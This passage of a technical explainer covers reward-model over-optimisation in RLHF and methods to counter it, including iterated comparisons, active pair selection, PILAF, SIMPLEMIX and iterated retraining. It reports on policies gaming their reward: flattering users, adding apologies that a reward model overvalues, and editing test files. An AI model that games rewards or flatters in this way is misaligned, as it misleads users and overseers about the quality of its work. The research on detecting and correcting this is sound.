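The exploit practically disappears, but the excellent answer now appears in training about a hundredth as often. If the excellent answer were as rare as the exploit, both would disappear. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that researchers had not yet tried most methods for limiting optimisation on frontier systems, and that the trade-off between safety and performance needed more study.

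The Alignment Forum post also lists a more selective option, in which developers would tell the model not to exploit the reward while it generates responses, but leave that instruction out of the prompt when they update the model. This steers exploration away from exploits without making the policy less varied in general. It depends on the model recognising an exploit, which is easier when the exploit is editing a test file than when it is adding apologies that a reward model scores too highly without anyone having noticed.

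### Comparisons that can correct an error

Developers who correct the reward model usually repeat RLHF in rounds, each time asking people to compare new pairs of responses from the updated policy. Anthropic and Meta have used this approach for Claude and Llama, according to *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025).

Variety among the new pairs matters because a comparison reveals only the difference between two replies' rewards. In the business-plan example, the reward model gives flattery 3 and a sound critique 2, but their true rewards are 0 and 2. It therefore predicts that people will prefer the flattery 73% of the time, when they would prefer it only 12% of the time. Comparing flattery with a critique exposes this error quickly, while comparing two flattering replies shows which one people like better but not that both scores are too high.

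If a policy flatters with probability f and otherwise gives the critique, a sampled pair contains one of each with probability 2f(1 − f). Out of 1,000 pairs, that is about 500 if the policy flatters half the time, 95 if it flatters 95% of the time and 2 if it flatters 99.9% of the time. Once a policy has collapsed onto an exploit, its responses therefore provide almost no evidence against the exploit, however many of them people label. The easiest fix is to pair the policy's responses with responses from an earlier version or another model.

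### How much the comparisons can support

Aouad and colleagues give a formal version of the argument for covering more responses. In their model, each possible response has an independent true reward, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Developers have M comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and may move the policy by a KL divergence of at most K. If each prompt makes a fraction p of all responses relevant, then

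gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The KL part of the bound has the same form as the earlier limit for normally distributed errors. The derivation of the data-dependent part starts with the responses that appear in no comparison. Their rewards are independent of the other responses' rewards, so the labels give no information about them, and their expected reward is still the overall average. Moving probability to these responses therefore adds nothing to the expected gain.

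Any gain must therefore come from responses that people have compared. Even with perfect knowledge of those, a policy could do no better than always choose the best one. Call the number of distinct compared responses V, and let Z be the amount by which the best relevant one exceeds the average, or zero if none does. For any positive t,

E[exp(tZ)] ≤ 1 + pV exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + pV) exp(t²σ²/2).

The first step replaces the exponential of a maximum with the sum of all the exponentials, which is at least as large. Because exp(t E[Z]) is never more than E[exp(tZ)], taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

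E[Z] ≤ ln(1 + pV)/t + tσ²/2.

The best choice of t makes the right-hand side equal to σ√(2 ln(1 + pV)). Each comparison involves two responses, so V is at most 2M, which gives the published formula.

With 1,000 comparisons, p = 1 and a KL budget large enough not to matter, the bound is 3.9 standard deviations if the comparisons cover 2,000 distinct responses and 2.8 if they cover only 50. The bound assumes perfect knowledge of every compared response, which 1,000 comparisons cannot provide for 2,000 responses, so this difference does not show that comparisons should be spread as widely as possible. The next table gives the largest gain possible with noise-free labels.

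| Use of 1,000 comparisons | Distinct responses | Upper bound | Best possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | 2,000 | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| Most of the pairs among 50 responses | 50 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Knockout tournament | 1,001 | 3.7 | 3.2 |

With separate pairs, all 1,000 winners look equally good, and the better of two random responses is on average only 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. Comparing the same 50 responses repeatedly reveals the best of them. Aouad and colleagues use this kind of design to prove that a policy can achieve a gain of the same general form as the bound. A knockout tournament does better, but it requires developers to see each result before choosing the next comparison, which the theorem does not allow. Covering more responses raises the maximum possible gain, but getting close to that maximum requires comparisons that link the responses together.

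A real reward model can also generalise from one response to similar ones. Aouad and colleagues' experiments depended on this. They labelled up to 300,000 comparisons with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on them. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold reward across all values of n.

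For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve, proportional to √(ln M) plus a constant, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks as M grew. A curve based on √M explained 80.3%, and a straight line explained 57.1%. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, which was not significantly different from the predicted curve. For the two larger proxies trained on clean labels, the predicted curve fit significantly better than ln M. The fits remained good, at about 95% or 96%, when random noise changed a third of the labels.

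These results show that the benefit of more comparisons grows very slowly. In the formula, going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the bound only from 3.9 to 5.2 standard deviations. The results are weaker evidence for the proof's explanation, because none of the test responses had appeared in a comparison, and the proof, read literally, implies no gain from such responses. The "responses" in the theory are better understood as kinds of response that recur across prompts.

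The experiment also did not vary how diverse the responses to a prompt were. Each training prompt had 300 separate pairs, and the researchers added comparisons by adding prompts. They list human preferences, policy training and choosing comparisons based on earlier results as future work.

### Choosing pairs for labelling

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, use earlier results to choose which responses to compare. For each prompt, their method samples 16 responses from a 9-billion-parameter policy. The reward model has 100 small prediction networks on top of a shared language model, and each predicts which response in a pair people would prefer. The method selects the pair on which these predictions vary most, sends it for labelling, and then updates both the reward model and the policy.

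One prompt asked whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral." The method thus finds useful contrasts among responses the policy already produces, without a diversity bonus.

A larger reward model, trained on human feedback, supplied the labels and evaluated the results. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000 labels collected in advance. Part of this tenfold reduction in labels came from updating the models continuously, which beat ordinary RLHF even without selecting uncertain pairs. Continuous relabelling alone did not keep training stable. Earlier methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed, and the researchers prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal.

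As with any ensemble, disagreement does not reveal errors that all the prediction networks share. If every network predicts a 73% chance that people prefer the flattery, but the true figure is 12%, the method would not select that pair for labelling because the networks agree. Also labelling some randomly chosen pairs could reveal such errors.

Collecting comparisons also calls for the opposite of pessimism, because disagreement between reward models makes a response worth showing to a person.

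Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, change how the policy generates the pairs. Half of the pairs come from the current policy as usual. For the other half, one response comes from an "optimistic" version of the policy and the other from a "conservative" version. At each token, these versions use probabilities proportional to

optimistic: π × (π / π_ref)^β

conservative: π × (π_ref / π)^β.

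The optimistic version exaggerates the changes made by training, and the conservative version partly reverses them. Suppose training has made the word "galactic" 100 times as likely as under the reference policy. With β = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the optimistic version multiplies the word's weight by a further 1.6 and the conservative version divides it by 1.6. A pair is then more likely to include one response that shows more of the change and one that shows less, which is the comparison needed to find out whether people like the change.

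Feng and colleagues also derive which comparisons are most informative. The two responses should be about equally good, so that the label is hard to predict, but should affect the model's parameters in very different ways. The factor P(1 − P) measures how hard the label is to predict, where P is the probability that people prefer the first response. It is 0.25 for equally good responses and about 0.05 when their rewards differ by 3. Pairing a good answer with nonsense therefore teaches the model little, however different the two are.

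The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model by direct preference optimization, with labels from a reward model instead of human raters. The same reward model also produced the final scores. All the runs in the table started from the same policy after a first round of training.

| Source of the pairs | Gold reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | −10.16 | 35.2 |
| Best and worst of 8, by the policy's own implied reward | −10.13 | 32.4 |
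| Current policy and reference policy | −10.51 | 22.9 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 |

PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training and labelling, although generating each pair took about 50% more computation. A separate test started from a policy that had over-fitted a fixed set of comparisons. With ordinary sampling, the policy moved rapidly away from the reference policy while gaining less and less reward. With PILAF, it ended with a higher reward at a much lower KL divergence. The tables give no error margins, and the experiments did not use human labels.

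### More varied preference data

A simpler approach is to make the compared responses more varied by any available means. Li and Khashabi (2025) tried this in *SIMPLEMIX* with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 60,000 prompts. They used a fixed reward model to label the response pairs, then trained the policy directly on them. The last column of the table gives the average score of the responses in the training pairs.

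| Responses in the training pairs | AlpacaEval win rate | Average reward-model score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.4% | – |
| Own responses, with a prompt asking for variety | 21.4% | −10.75 |
| Own responses, temperature 1 | 26.9% | −9.44 |
| Own responses, temperature 3 | 26.2% | −10.77 |
| Half own, half from other models | 29.4% | −3.39 |

When Li and Khashabi prompted the model for different answers, the trained policy ended up worse than with no training. They inspected the responses and found that most were varied but poor. Mixing the model's own responses with those from other models worked better than using either source alone. Alone, the model's own responses, sampled at a lower temperature, scored 27.3%, and the other models' responses scored 27.9%. An even split worked best, and keeping only the highest-scoring 40% of the other models' pairs improved the result further.

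The mixture's advantage may come more from the quality of the responses than from their variety. Some of the outside responses came from GPT-4, and the average score in the mixed data was far higher. Training on the model's own responses gave better results on mathematics and coding, by about 6 and 7 percentage points, while training on other models' responses gave better results on creative writing and recommendations, by about 3 points each.

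This experiment does not show which data are best for repairing a reward model. Poor responses give a policy trained directly on them little to imitate, but a reward model needs training on bad responses that it overvalues. These are most useful when they come from the policy that is exploiting the reward model, because other models' responses, however varied and excellent, may include no examples of what that policy has most recently learned to do.

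### Whether repeated retraining ends over-fitting

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the whole cycle over four rounds. In each round, a 410-million-parameter policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new 70-million-parameter proxy reward model. They then optimised a policy against the proxy for 6,000 steps of PPO. They repeated most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds.

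Retraining greatly reduced over-fitting and delayed it to higher KL divergences, but did not end it. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 and eventually fell below the starting policy's level. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergences and was closer to the proxy score, though a small gap remained under every design. Most of the improvement had come by the third round. In every round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores drifted apart again once the policy had moved far enough from the responses in the latest comparisons.

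The diminishing returns resemble those in Gao and colleagues' untested calculation, in which k rounds of retraining add b·d·ln k to the gold score. The second round would add 0.69 times b·d, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29. The resemblance is loose because Gao and colleagues assumed that each round continues from the previous policy, whereas Wolf and colleagues got their best results by starting again.

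Keeping all the comparisons from earlier rounds worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. This gave the fourth reward model 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, so part of the benefit came from having more data. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first one, which had the same amount of data. That improvement must have come from labelling the responses of a policy that had already begun to exploit its reward.

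Averaging the scores or parameters of reward models from different rounds did little better than using the latest model. With larger proxies of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to keeping all the data.

Recovery depended most on which policy each round started from. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable. When the researchers continued from the latest policy, it over-fitted again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the loss of entropy during prolonged training. Starting from a blend of the latest policy and the policy it had started from gave steady improvement on average, but runs that had over-fitted badly did not recover.

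A policy whose responses have narrowed is thus harder to retrain even after the reward model improves, and it produces fewer useful contrasts for the next round of labels. Restarting restores the lost variety but discards what the policy has learned. A diversity bonus during the rounds might preserve both, but Wolf and colleagues did not test one.
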